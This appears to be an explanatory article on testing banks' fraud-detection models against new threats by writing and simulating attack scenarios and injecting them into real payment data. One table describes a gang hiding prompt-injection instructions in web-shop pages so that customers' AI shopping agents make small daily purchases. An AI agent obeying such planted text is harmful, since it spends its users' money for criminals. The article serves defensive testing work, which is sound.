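# Testing machine-learning models against new threats by simulating them first

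## Why past data cannot show how a detector handles a new threat

Banks and payment companies use machine-learning models, here called detectors, to pick out the few payments, accounts or logins that may be criminal. A detector gives each event a risk score. Its builders train it on past events labelled with the recorded verdict, such as fraud or not fraud, then test how well its scores agree with labels they held back. This works for crimes the institution already knows about, but it does not show what the detector would do with a novel threat, meaning a pattern of attack for which the institution has no labelled examples, even if other institutions know it well. One way to find out is to make artificial examples of the attack, run them through the detector and count how many it flags.

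Testing against simulated events is older than the machine-learning models discussed here. In a financial stress test, a bank describes an event that has not happened, such as house prices falling by a third while unemployment doubles, and works out how it would affect the bank's loans. *Synthetic Data's New Wave* (Heires, 2021) quotes the risk manager Aaron Brown on the artificial data that people in his field made for stress tests and scenario analysis in the 1980s and 1990s, before anyone called it synthetic. The same exercise on a detector produces a count of alerts instead of an estimate of losses.

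The most useful official figures, from the European Central Bank (ECB), suggest that roughly a third of the large euro-area banks it supervises use AI to detect fraud. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) drew on 13 banks, ten of which used AI against fraud. The ECB puts those ten at about 26% of the supervised banks with such a system in production, which implies some 38 of the 110 banks in the 2024 returns. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that AI use, including for fraud detection, rose strongly between 2023 and 2024. Some sources give higher figures, but for AI of any kind. Machado (2026), in *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, reports that more than 85% of large supervised banks use it, as do 86% of the 196 respondents to a British survey summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

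The detectors look for fraudulent transactions, stolen accounts, false identities and dishonest loan applications. The European Banking Authority's list of uses (EBA, 2025) also includes detecting patterns that point to money laundering or terrorist financing.

### From payment to label

When a customer sends €2,400 to a new payee from her phone shortly before midnight, the bank's software turns the payment into a row of numbers, called features, before the money leaves. Some features describe the payment itself, such as the amount, the hour and whether the account has paid this payee before. Others compare it with the account's history, such as how far the amount exceeds her usual transfer or how many payments she has made in the past hour. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that fraud detection usually relies on the second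 kind, which combines information from many transactions. The same payment can therefore look normal for one account and suspicious for another.

The detector turns the row into a score, say between 0 and 1. A typical method at the workshop banks was gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, fits each to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. Some banks use neural networks instead. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the system raises an alert and an investigator looks into it, perhaps by calling the customer. If the customer denies making the payment, the investigator records it as fraud. This record, called the label, is added to the data the bank will use to build its next detector.

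Singh and colleagues found that none of the 13 banks in their study lets a model keep learning after deployment, because the banks want their models to be stable and auditable. When a new attack begins, a bank therefore relies on a detector whose training ended before the attack started.

The threshold has a lot to do with staffing. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its investigators can review 500 cases. Those 500 cases are the alert budget. The bank sets the threshold so that, on an ordinary day, only the 500 highest scores pass it. If 60 of the 500 turn out to be fraud, then:

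- recall, the share of true threats that the detector flags, is 60 out of 100, or 60%;
- precision, the share of flagged cases that are true threats, is 60 out of 500, or 12%.

Accuracy is a useless measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. Real fraud is at least as rare by value as in the example. The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses* puts European fraud at about 0.002% of payment value in 2024, which still came to €4.2 billion.

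The budget also means that a fairly high score may not be enough to catch a new attack. Investigators see only the top 0.05% of payments by score, so a payment can be among the 10,000 in that day's top 1% and still not be reviewed.

### What a held-out sample and a back-test measure

The most common way to test a detector is on a held-out sample. The builders set aside a random fifth of the labelled records, fit the model to the rest, and then compute recall and precision on the held-out fifth. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same months and contain the same kinds of fraud. A good result means that the detector can recognise more cases of the kinds of fraud it was fitted to.

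A back-test is harder to pass because the test period can contain things the training period did not. The builders might fit the model to payments from January through June, then score it on payments from July through September. If a new scam began in August and the bank has since recognised it, the back-test measures how the detector would have handled something new. But it can do this only for new scams that somebody has already found and labelled. If nobody has noticed the scam yet, the back-test counts its payments as legitimate.

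Labels often arrive late, which makes this problem worse. A cardholder may not dispute a charge until she reads her statement, and a fraudulent loan can look normal until the borrower stops paying. A bank that reports suspected money laundering to the authorities often hears nothing back, so it may never learn whether it was right. Labels are therefore poorest for the most recent months, where a new threat is most likely to be.

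Past data also mislabel undetected crime as legitimate. Investigators look at payments that raised an alert, and customers complain about payments that cost them money, but every other payment is recorded as legitimate by default. The next detector, trained on these records, then treats the patterns of crime that the previous one missed as safe.

In the example, suppose customers later report 25 of the 40 frauds the detector missed. The bank now has 85 labelled frauds, and 15 that nobody will ever label. Suppose also that a gang has opened accounts under invented identities and moves small sums between them to build up a respectable history before borrowing money and disappearing. These transfers add 20 fraudulent payments a day. The detector flags none of them, and no customer reports them because the account holders are invented.

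| | In reality | In the bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 120 | 85 |
| Frauds flagged | 60 | 60 |
| Recall | 50% | 71% |
| Precision | 12% | 12% |

The new scheme lowered true recall from 60% to 50%, but neither figure in the right-hand column changed. A larger held-out sample would not reveal the drop, because it would be labeled the same way.

ESRB (2025), a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, lists being "history-constrained" among the risks of AI because systems that rely on past data struggle with unforeseen extreme events. The concern there is excessive risk-taking more than crime, but a fraud detector also depends on past data.

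### Which kind of shift a new attack produces

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. There are three kinds, which affect a detector in very different ways. Here *x* stands for the features of a payment and *y* for whether it is a threat.

A shift in the inputs, usually called covariate shift, changes P(*x*), the mix of payments, but not P(*y* | *x*), the chance that a payment with given features is a threat. For example, a bank that takes over a rival with richer customers will process more large transfers, though a large transfer from a given sort of customer is no riskier than before. A given score still indicates the same risk. The main problem is that more payments may score above the threshold than the staff can review.

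Prior shift, or label shift, is a change in how common the threat is, P(*y*), while each class looks the same as before. If the familiar frauds in the example double from 100 to 200 a day, the same threshold catches 120 of them. Recall stays at 60%, precision rises from 12% to about 21%, and investigators get 560 alerts a day instead of 500. The extra alerts are a minor problem that can be fixed by resetting the threshold.

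Concept shift, also called concept drift, is a change in P(*y* | *x*), so the same inputs imply something different about the threat. Customers can cause it as well as criminals. Lunghi and colleagues cite people's changing habits as a reason fraud systems must keep adapting.

A new attack changes all three quantities, but the harm comes from the change in P(*y* | *x*). Suppose the bank handles 10,000 payments a day of €200 to €300 to first-time payees, and one of them is fraudulent. The gang's 20 payments all fall in this group. The group grows by 0.2%, too little for any monitor of the inputs to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. Fraud across the whole bank rises from 100 payments in a million to 120. Within the group, however, the chance of fraud rises about twenty-one-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 21 in 10,020, while the detector still scores payments using the old probability.

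Some attacks are easier to spot because they use something that barely existed when the bank gathered its data, such as a payment service launched last month, so the inputs shift visibly too. The old data don't show how risky such payments are, so the model must extrapolate to score them. A model made of decision trees will give the new payment the score of whichever group of old payments its branches sort it into.

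This is also why monitoring cannot close the gap by itself. Machado wants banks to watch their models continuously for drift. Banks can detect drift in the inputs without labels, but they need labels to detect that a familiar-looking payment now means something else, and they have none for a novel threat.

### Wait, look for anomalies, or simulate

A bank in this position can wait. Eventually the invented customers default on their loans, investigators trace the accounts, and the bank has real labelled examples to test against and learn from, which are better than any artificial data. Until then, the fraud continues. At 20 payments a day, about 3,600 payments go through in the six months before the first defaults, and the bank then loses money on the loans as well. Waiting may well be sensible for a threat that does little harm per event.

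The bank can also add an anomaly detector, a model that scores how unusual an event is and needs no labels. This helps against attacks that stand out, but many unusual payments are innocent, and the gang in the example has deliberately made its activity look ordinary. Lunghi and colleagues describe a class of "mimicry attacks", first studied in network intrusion, that escape detection by copying the characteristics of normal data. An anomaly detector also shares the alert budget, and its recall on new threats is unknown and has to be measured by experiment, so the bank would have a second model to test.

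A bank can instead simulate an attack. Analysts write a scenario that describes a possible one precisely enough to generate data from it. Software then produces events that follow the scenario, perhaps the payment histories of 200 invented customers, and mixes them with ordinary activity. The detector scores all of this activity at its usual threshold. If it flags only 9 of the 200, the bank has found a serious gap without losing any money to it.

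The result applies only to attacks that resemble the scenario, which somebody must first have thought of. It doesn't show whether anyone will attempt such an attack, or how often. Brown, the risk manager whom Heires interviewed, expects machine learning to reduce the unknowns only slightly and crises to keep happening. Still, a bank can act on the finding that its detector would probably miss such an attack, and neither the held-out sample nor the back-test could have produced that finding.

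### Simulating to test and simulating to train

People make artificial fraud data both to train models and to test them, and much of the writing on the subject does not clearly separate the two purposes. In Heires, for instance, Alexandra Ebert of Mostly AI, a company that sells data-generation software, recommends synthetic data both for adding to the few fraud cases in a training set, so that the model predicts better, and for supplying edge cases to test a finished system. Both uses are reasonable, but success in one is not evidence about the other.

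The Financial Conduct Authority's *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024), which an expert group wrote with the British regulator's staff, treats data augmentation as one theme and system testing and model validation as another. Data augmentation means expanding the data used to build a model.

Augmenting a detector's training data usually means adding variations on frauds that the bank has already labelled. The bank can check whether this worked by training the detector with and without the extra data and comparing recall on real frauds it held back. A test for a novel threat, by contrast, needs events unlike the labelled ones, and the bank has no real examples to compare them with. Software that learns to imitate past records is, on its own, a poor source of such events. Luther Klein of the consultancy Accenture similarly warns in Heires that synthetic data can only mimic real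 data and may not cover all the outliers.

When a detector fails a simulated test, adding the simulated events to its training data may be the right repair, but the benefits can be narrow. Lunghi and colleagues reviewed work on adversarial training, which adds deliberately evasive examples to a model's training data. They report that it makes models much more robust to the attacks included but typically gives no guarantee against other types. It can also reduce accuracy on everything else.

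Training a detector on a simulator's output also makes that simulator a poor test. A second run measures how well the detector recognises the simulator's output, including any quirk that real criminals would not share, such as amounts that are always round. Recall on the simulated attack could rise from 5% to 95% while the detector still missed the real one. A bank that wants to use simulated attacks for both training and testing has to keep some scenarios out of training, and preferably have someone else build them.

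## Choosing which unseen events to simulate

A bank that wants to test its detector on something new first has to decide how new. There are roughly four degrees:

- A *variant* is a known attack with changed details, such as stolen-card purchases in smaller amounts.
- A *recombination* joins known steps in a way the bank has no record of, such as taking over accounts with stolen passwords and then using them to claim false refunds.
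- An *import* is an attack that has hit other banks, countries or industries but not this bank.
- An *unconceived* attack is one that nobody has thought of.

Simulation can cover variants, recombinations and imports, but someone has to think of each scenario first. It therefore cannot cover attacks nobody has thought of, the "unknown unknowns" that the FCA's expert group mentions.

That limit may matter less than it seems. Andries Maritz of Entersekt, which sells authentication to banks, says in Bizcommunity's *How AI in fraud is turning banks' own defenses against them* that existing attack patterns are becoming more adaptable and realistic, but that he is not seeing new types of fraud. PYMNTS's *Fraudsters Leave Patterns, and AWS Wants AI to Follow Them* describes attacks that criminals assemble from packaged software and change faster than a bank can rewrite a rule. These are vendors'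 views, but if they are right, most new attacks next year will be variants and recombinations of existing ones.

### Where scenarios come from

The easiest scenarios to find are already published. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) groups the techniques of online fraud under seven goals, or tactics: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, defence evasion, positioning (preparing the ground inside an account), execution and monetisation. Contributors included Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds. Threat reports provide more recent material, such as Visa's twice-yearly report, which American Banker covers in *Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud* (2026). Catalogues like F3 are excellent sources of attacks that have already hit other firms, which nobody can dismiss as far-fetched. But F3 excludes purely theoretical techniques by design,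 so a bank that uses no other source will test only attacks that have already happened.

Experts can go further, because they know things that no report contains, such as which checks staff skip on a busy day. The usual structured method is to question investigators, call-centre staff and product managers separately and in writing, circulate the answers without names, and let everyone revise. They are questioned separately because the first confident speaker in an open meeting tends to set the subject. The drawback is the amount of expert time needed. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two attack paths for a three-day cyber-defence exercise in Singapore took up to 30 person-months of expert work. That included making the attacks function on a real network, so a written fraud scenario should take far less work.

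A team can also generate recombinations mechanically. If it lists five techniques under each of F3's seven tactics and picks one from each, it gets 5⁷ = 78,125 possible chains, most of them nonsense. The team can discard any chain in which a step lacks what it needs. For example, a criminal cannot raise the payment limit on an account he has not entered. It can then use pairwise testing, a method from software engineering that requires only that every two techniques from different tactics appear together in at least one scenario. The seven tactics form 21 pairs, each with 25 combinations of techniques, so there are 525 technique pairs to cover. Each scenario covers 21 of them, so the team needs at least 25 scenarios, and about 30 are enough if all the pairs make sense. These scenarios may miss a weakness that appears only when three particular steps occur together.

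Some evidence suggests that chains are worth simulating. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested AI customer-service agents for banks against hand-written frauds, including chains in which something the caller did earlier makes a normally acceptable request unsafe. Four agents withstood between 49% and 65% of the 107 attacks, and the chains were among the hardest to withstand. Customer-service agents differ from fraud detectors, but a detector that scores payments one at a time could plausibly struggle with chains too.

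### What would pay, and what would hurt

Another way to find scenarios is to work out which attacks would be profitable for a criminal under the bank's present controls. The expected profit from *n* attempts is *n*(*pv* − *c*) − *F*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *v* is the income from a success, *c* is the cost of an attempt and *F* is the cost of setting up. The team looks for attempts where *p* is high because they fall just outside a control, such as payments €1 below the amount at which the bank asks for confirmation.

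A team choosing which attacks to simulate should recalculate how profitable each one is for criminals when costs change. A theft that brings in €8 once in fifty attempts earns an average of €0.16 per attempt, so it loses money if each attempt costs €2 but makes money if each costs €0.02. Visa's Michael Jabbara told American Banker that criminals can now automate attacks with far less technical skill than before. Fast account opening creates a similar opportunity. In *When AI meets fraud* (Ciobanu, 2026), the fraud adviser Mary Ann Miller describes criminals opening accounts in bulk, often at newer banks that compete on how quickly they accept customers. This reasoning works less well for attackers who do not want money, such as saboteurs.

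In a reverse stress test, analysts assume a certain amount of damage and then look for events that could cause it. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes one that 110 banks carried out. The supervisor told each bank to devise a geopolitical scenario that would lower its core capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points.

A team testing a fraud detector might start by imagining that a gang steals €1 million in a month through one scheme. If each payment is small enough to escape notice, say €8, the gang needs 125,000 of them, or 25 from each of 5,000 customers. Stealing 5,000 passwords is a lot of work, so the team asks what those customers might have in common that would let a gang reach them all at once, such as a shop, a phone app, or perhaps software that buys things for them.

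ECB Banking Supervision warns that if a bank needs implausibly severe shocks to reach the target, it may be very safe, or its models may be insensitive to the scenario. Likewise, a fraud team that can reach €1 million only by assuming 100,000 stolen accounts in one night may have strong controls, or may have overlooked an easier route.

According to *Crisis?*, an article on Risk.net, the ECB set the exercise just under three months before the Strait of Hormuz closed, and some banks concentrated on tariffs. About a quarter of the banks named a Middle East conflict that included the closure. That share doesn't measure how well banks can forecast, because the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it rather than the most likely one, and any bank that finished its scenario after the closure already knew about it.

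### Language models as scenario writers

FedPayments Improvement, a Federal Reserve website, suggests using generative AI to simulate and uncover new types of fraud. Research from 2025 and 2026, mostly in neighbouring fields, offers better evidence that generated scenarios are plausible than that they are new. In *Auspex* (2025), experts mostly agreed that the security threats a model had written for their systems were realistic. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), workers rated 450 model-written scenarios about AI agents in their own jobs, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility but 2.96 for originality. A second language model gave lower ratings to the full set of 8,356, including 1.80 for originality.

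In the most telling comparison, by Tung and colleagues, participants in the Singapore exercise faced human-written and AI-generated attacks without knowing which was which. The 75 who rated them found the two kinds equally believable, to within 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. Yet the two generated attacks used only 6 and 8 techniques, while the two human-written ones used 16 and 10. Four attacks are a small sample, and the generated ones used fewer techniques partly because the system that produced them searched mainly for published software flaws. Its language model also dates from September 2025, so current models may well do better. Still, the result should worry anyone who plans to have a panel approve generated scenarios, because the panel could find them all convincing and not notice how little they vary.

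*ThreatForest* (2026) warns that a model judging generated threats can share blind spots with the model that wrote them. An independent judge from another model family came within one grade of the original ratings 97.6% of the time, but this agreement doesn't show that the list of threats is complete, since both models could miss the same ones. Checks for plain errors are more dependable. *ThreatForest* rejects any threat that refers to a component the system does not have, and asks an expert to mark false alarms. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), human reviewers noted problems in 13 of 160 generated scenarios on the safety of AI agents, most often an unclear role or task, or a scenario that did not match its risk label.

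It therefore makes sense to use a language model to write many variants of a scenario that a person devised, or to turn the mechanical recombinations into readable stories. When the model generates new scenarios, the bank should treat it as one source among several.

### What a usable scenario states

"Criminals will exploit AI agents" is too vague to simulate, because two engineers would build completely different data from it. A usable scenario states who acts, what they want, what access they have, what they do, when they do it and how much money is involved. It also states what the bank could observe, what the scenario's writers assumed and why they find it plausible. Pai and Xian also record what the attacker does not know and the latest point at which the bank can usefully step in, and both are worth copying.

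In the example below, a gang hijacks an AI shopping agent, which is software that a customer allows to search for goods and pay for them. The gang does this by prompt injection, planting text where the agent will read it and mistake it for an instruction.

| Item | Hijacked shopping agents |
|---|---|
| Actor | A gang running 40 small web shops under false names |
| Aim | €1 million within a month |
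| Access | The gang controls its own product pages, which agents read. It has no passwords or card numbers and does not know the bank's threshold. Each agent can spend up to €30 per purchase and €300 a month |
| Steps | The shops trade honestly for 30 days. The gang then hides instructions in the pages. Agents that read them start buying a cheap digital file every day, from a different shop each time. The shops deliver a worthless file, so the orders look complete. The gang withdraws the takings weekly |
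| Timing | One purchase per customer per day for 25 days, at hours when that agent usually buys. The bank can prevent all loss only before the first withdrawal |
| Amounts | €5 to €11, averaging €8, from 5,000 customers |
| Observable traces | Valid credentials and ordinary amounts, but thousands of customers begin paying the same 40 young shops. Disputes arrive late |
| Assumptions | 5,000 customers use agents that obey the hidden text. The agents' maker does not fix the fault for 25 days. Customers overlook small charges |
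| Why plausible | Sham shops, small charges and prompt injection all exist already. One planted text can reach many customers, so each theft costs almost nothing |

This example recombines familiar parts, and the trade press offers some support for its setting. Help Net Security's *The future of payment fraud could be automated* (2026) reports that automated testing of stolen card details is becoming more common and that AI agents could take over many stages of payment fraud. PYMNTS's *The Next Fraud Frontier Is the Impostor Who Passes Every Check* (2026) describes payment credentials that limit what an AI agent may use them for. The gang in the example stays within those limits.

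Writing the assumptions down lets the team vary them. If customers noticed after 10 days instead of 25, the loss would fall from €1 million to €400,000. The first assumption is probably the weakest, and the bank could ask the agents' makers about it before building anything.

The traces need the same scrutiny. The number of customers who share the same new shops is a better clue than repetition, but a detector can use it only if its features compare customers with one another. Tim Joslyn of the payments company Paymentology told PYMNTS that behaviour which looks ordinary every time it repeats is often the clearest sign that no human is behind it. Repetition would not help much here, because a legitimate shopping agent that reorders coffee every Monday also repeats itself.

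The scenario should also define what counts as one occurrence. The hijacked agents make 5,000 purchases a day, while the bank in the earlier example can review 500 cases, so even a perfect detector of single purchases would flag far more than the investigators could review. Counting each shop as one case makes more sense.

### Dividing the effort without probabilities

Nobody knows how likely an unseen attack is, and if the team invents a probability for every scenario, the invented figures will decide the ranking. A break-even calculation requires less guesswork. Suppose a test costs *c*, has a chance *q* of exposing a gap, and would save the bank *L* if the attack came after the repair. The test pays for itself when the probability of the attack exceeds *c*/(*qL*). With a cost of €20,000, an even chance of finding a gap and €800,000 saved, the break-even probability is 5%. The team then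 only has to agree on whether the attack is more likely than 1 in 20, which is much easier than agreeing on an exact probability. The value of *q* is also a guess, but results from earlier tests can improve it.

Some scenarios can be ranked without estimating probabilities. A scenario should be simulated before another if it would do at least as much harm, be at least as easy for criminals to carry out, and cost no more to build.

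For the remaining events, it is usually better to start with crude versions of many scenarios, then spend money on detail where the detector does badly or the possible loss is large. ECB Banking Supervision also stressed the value of multiple scenarios after its exercise. The team should reserve part of the budget for imports and recombinations, because variants are so cheap to produce that they will otherwise take up the whole programme.

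### Coverage grids and independent authors

Many teams will want to track their progress on a coverage grid, with types of fraud down the side and, for example, payment channels across the top. The grid stops a team from writing forty card-fraud scenarios and none about money mules, whose accounts receive and pass on stolen money. Pai and Xian use a simple version for most of their public set, with nine tasks for each of ten fraud mechanisms.

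A full grid shows only that Pai and Xian filled every cell they defined. An attack they did not think of has no row, so leaving it out does not lower the score. If they had thought of only eight mechanisms, they could have claimed the same complete coverage with 72 tasks.

Comparing the rows with outside lists helps, though less than you might expect from the number of lists, because the lists borrow from one another. Bergeron and colleagues, for instance, drew on four earlier fraud frameworks, so a gap in all four could easily have carried over into theirs.

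Having people write scenarios independently is a better remedy, and the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios are missing. Suppose two analysts work separately and write 20 and 15 scenarios, with 10 on both lists, so they have 25 different scenarios. The second analyst found half of the first one's scenarios. If she found about half of all possible scenarios, the total is about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30, and about five are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them they catch again.

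The estimate is too low if the analysts think alike, and they probably do because they have read the same reports. Separate authors often come up with the same events. ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, notes that 86 of the 110 banks in the ECB exercise named cyberattacks as a relevant disruption, and 57 ranked them first among non-financial disruptions. The banks may have agreed because cyberattacks are the main danger, or because they had all been reading the same news.

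The people who write the scenarios should differ in what they know. They might include an investigator, a product designer, someone from a bank in another country, and a professional tester who attacks systems. Each should write a list before seeing the grid or anyone else's ideas. The team can then record how many new scenarios each person adds. If the fifth member of the fraud department adds none, the bank should ask somebody outside the department before it stops looking.

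## Building the simulated events

A team has to convert a finished scenario from prose into rows of numbers that a detector can process. It can script the attack payment by payment and insert it among real records, which is called injection. It can simulate a whole population of customers and criminals who follow rules. Or it can train a generator on past data and use it to produce more. Injection is usually the place to start when testing a deployed detector, because the customers are real and the team has to invent only the attack.

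### Artificial outbreaks in real clinic records

Public-health researchers were already testing their software on simulated attacks twenty years ago, because they had almost no examples of the attacks they had to prepare for. The software, called syndromic surveillance, counts clinic visits for symptoms such as coughing and raises an alarm when the count is unusually high. In *Simulated Anthrax Attacks and Syndromic Surveillance* (2005), Nordin, Goodman and colleagues tested a working system at a Minnesota medical group with about 250,000 patients. They simulated a release of anthrax into the ventilation of the Mall of America.

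For each postal area, the researchers multiplied the number of mall visitors who lived there by the share of residents who used the group's clinics, and then by an assumed infection rate. If 500 visitors came from an area where 9% of residents were patients, an infection rate of 20% would add 9 sick people to the records. The researchers based the timing of these patients' visits on the 1979 accidental release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union. They generated 1,000 random versions of the attack at each infection rate, gave each a random date in a year of real clinic visits, and ran the detection software on the result.

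When set to give about four false alarms a year, the system caught all 1,000 attacks at an infection rate of 40%, 926 at 20% and only 57 at 4%. Kaufmann, Pesik and Meltzer (2005) calculated in *Syndromic Surveillance in Bioterrorist Attacks* that a 15% rate would mean about 19,000 cases. The system missed three in ten attacks at a slightly higher rate, 16%.

The real background made a large difference. At the 16% rate, the system caught 87% of summer attacks but only 53% of winter ones, when coughs are common anyway. *A software tool for creating simulated outbreaks to benchmark surveillance systems* (Cassa, Iancu and colleagues, 2005) illustrates this by adding the same 56 artificial visits to a hospital's quiet week of 120 real visits and to a busy week of 472. The growth is obvious in the quiet week but hard to see in the busy one.

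One of Nordin's results is somewhat suspect. The system caught every attack released on a Sunday but only 35% of those released on a Tuesday, and it did best when the extra visits peaked at a weekend. Only 4 of the 20 clinics open at weekends, so fewer real visits obscure the simulated ones. But the published method doesn't mention reducing the simulated visits to match. If they continued at the full rate while most clinics were closed, the system was partly detecting an error in the simulation.

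Alarms can also go off by coincidence, for example because real influenza arrives in the same week as the simulated epidemic. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record* describes a good way to exclude these alarms. The researchers ran their software on two copies of the same records, one with the artificial epidemic and one without, and counted only the alarms that were unique to the first copy. They repeated this with the epidemic starting in 51 different weeks. A bank can run the same comparison on payment records.

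Other researchers build simulated outbreaks from real ones. Texier, Jackson and colleagues (2017), in *Building test data from real outbreaks for evaluating detection algorithms*, rescale the curve of a historical outbreak and resample cases from it. This produces believable curves, even for very unlikely outbreaks, but it works best for variants of past outbreaks.

Injecting simulated events into real data leaves out how people would react to those events. People who heard about an anthrax attack would crowd into clinics whether or not they were ill, and customers who heard about a scam would call their bank. This omission hardly matters for a small, secret attack.

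### A mule ring in four weeks of payments

Injecting payments takes more care than injecting patients, because a payment changes the accounts at both ends. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its detector would notice this ring of money mules:

- A gang recruits ten students who already have accounts at the bank.
- Over four weeks, 80 scam victims at other banks each send €900 to one of the students, eight victims per student.
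- Each time, the student keeps €45 and forwards €855 within two hours to one of two collector accounts, also at the bank. Each collector serves five students.
- Once a week, each collector sends the €8,550 it has received abroad.

The script contains 80 payments in, 80 transfers to the collectors and 8 transfers abroad, 168 in all. The team adds them to a copy of four weeks of real payments, which also includes the earlier data needed to compute the detector's features.

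**Account histories.** The students in the scenario are existing customers, so the team should pick ten real student accounts in the copied data and add the payments to those. The accounts will then keep their ordinary activity, such as wages, rent and food purchases, without which they would be much too easy to spot. Creating twelve new accounts would be easier, but the detector may flag them for being new. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026), a study of a laundering detector for instant payments, found that the highest scores were concentrated on payments to new accounts with almost no earlier connections.

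The choice of accounts matters too. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of bank customers and money launderers, rejects a whole group of criminal payments unless every link between sender and receiver survives, each role goes to an account whose usual activity suits it, and the payments fit into the available time in the right order. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), another laundering simulator, drops a normal pattern if the network has no room for it but inserts laundering patterns regardless, creating new links where necessary. A detector could learn to spot those odd links instead of the laundering. The fit shouldn't be perfect, though, because the detector should be able to pick up on activity that is out of character for an account holder, such as a student receiving an extra €7,200 in a month.

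**Counterparties.** Each of the 80 victims needs a different identity. If the software gives them all the same placeholder account number, each student appears to receive money from only one person, which hides the most useful clue, that the payments come from different people. Transfers between a student and a collector must appear in both accounts, as money out of one and money into the other.

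**Balances.** A student with €150 cannot send €855 until the victim's €900 has arrived. After the first round she has €195, and after all eight she has €360 more than she started with, apart from her ordinary spending. The team has to recalculate every later balance on the account. Otherwise the data will show a customer spending money she doesn't have, which the bank's systems would normally have blocked, and the detector might flag the payment for that reason alone.

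Some of the money may never reach the bank's records. Östman and colleagues let launderers hold cash in a separate balance that the bank cannot see. A launderer who lives on cash leaves a faint trace, because the money in their bank account sits idle.

After adding the payments, the team must recompute the features that summarise an account's recent activity. The table shows what happens to four of them when one student makes her eighth transfer to the collector. In the original data, two people had paid her a total of €1,450 in the previous 28 days, and one person had paid the collector.

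| Feature | Not recomputed | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| People who paid the student in the past 28 days | 2 | 10 |
| Money the student received in the past 28 days | €1,450 | €8,650 |
| Her earlier transfers to this collector | 0 | 7 |
| Accounts that paid the collector in the past 28 days | 1 | 6 |

If the team kept the old values, the detector would score a student with a part-time job who sends someone €855. It would probably miss the ring, and the bank would blame the detector for a fault in the test. The last row is a network feature, which depends on what other customers do, so the team has to recompute it for every account near the ring, including those of innocent customers who pay a collector.

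Each feature may use only what the bank would have known at the time. For a payment at time *t* and a window of length *W*, Abolfadl counts events at times *s* that satisfy *t* − *W* ≤ *s* < *t*. This excludes the payment itself and anything in the same millisecond. It sounds trivial, but his automated tests found three errors that code review had missed:

- An account's first payment received a history of one earlier payment instead of none.
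- The software confused an account's incoming history with its outgoing history.
- Payments in the same millisecond counted as earlier ones.

Abolfadl says all three would have made the detector look better than it was. The last is a particular risk with scripted payments, because a carelessly written script may give dozens of them the same timestamp. His strongest test, which is easy to copy, replaces everything from time *t* onwards with different events, recomputes the features, and checks that no value from before *t* has changed.

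The team keeps the labels in a separate list that the detector never sees, which records the 168 payments and the ring they belong to. The team also has to decide how far along a chain of payments the laundering label applies. *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models* (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023) applies it to every payment in the chain. If A pays B $100 from a crime, B passes $50 to C and C passes $25 to D, all three payments count as laundering. This is sensible for tracing funds, but applied strictly here it could label a student's pizza purchase as laundering. Counting whole rings instead of single payments avoids this problem.

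One ring is too small a sample, so the team should repeat the injection with other students and start dates, as Nordin and colleagues did with their 1,000 attacks. Building the first ring takes most of the work.

### Innocent activity with the same outline

Suppose the detector flags nine of the ten students. It may be detecting money laundering, or it may flag anyone who collects money from several people and passes it on. Someone organising a holiday for eight friends does the same when each friend sends her €900 and she pays a travel agent. The team can check by injecting ten holiday organisers too. If the detector flags eight of them, it has learned only the payment pattern they share with the launderers.

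Benign look-alikes should resemble the attack in everything except what makes it a crime. *Quantum-Inspired Contextual Learning for Sparse-Ring Fraud Detection in Dynamic Transaction Graphs* (Tonekaboni and Yamauchi, 2026) simulates fraud as a ring in which A pays B, B pays C and C pays A, with several days between transfers. In the look-alike, the last transfer goes from A to C instead, so the money never returns to A. The timing and type of transfer are similar.

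Their best model scored 0.895 at telling completed rings from ordinary activity, on a measure that combines precision and recall across thresholds and has a maximum of 1. When broken rings replaced the ordinary activity, both types of model scored lower with most sets of features. With a mixture of broken rings and ordinary activity, one model's score dropped from 0.856 to 0.695. The experiment was tiny, with six accounts per simulated history and about 39 histories in each test set, and the researchers did not repeat it with different random seeds. I wouldn't rely on the exact size of the drop, but it is hardly surprising that scores fell.

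Sometimes the data do not contain enough information to tell a look-alike from the threat. If the holiday organiser pays an individual who owns a villa, her payments may be identical to a mule's in every feature the bank computes. No detector using those features could tell the two apart, so the bank would need other evidence, such as the customer's answer to a question.

Another advantage of injection is that real background data already contain holiday organisers, club treasurers and flatmates who split the rent. In a fully artificial world, the designer has to remember to add them. AMLSim, an early laundering simulator from IBM, includes some. According to Östman and colleagues, its normal and suspicious patterns both include many accounts paying into one and one account paying out to many.

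### Simulating the whole population

If a bank cannot use real background data, perhaps because an outside supplier is running the test or the attack crosses several banks, it can use an agent-based simulator. In the simulator, artificial people, companies and criminals follow rules, and their payments make up a dataset.

Chen and colleagues' simulator, for example, first gives each customer a lasting profile, including a typical payment size and active hours. Then, for each simulated hour, it chooses who will pay and whom they will pay, favouring nearby accounts, popular shops and people they have paid before. It draws the amounts and updates everyone's history. Habits form because each payment makes another to the same person more likely.

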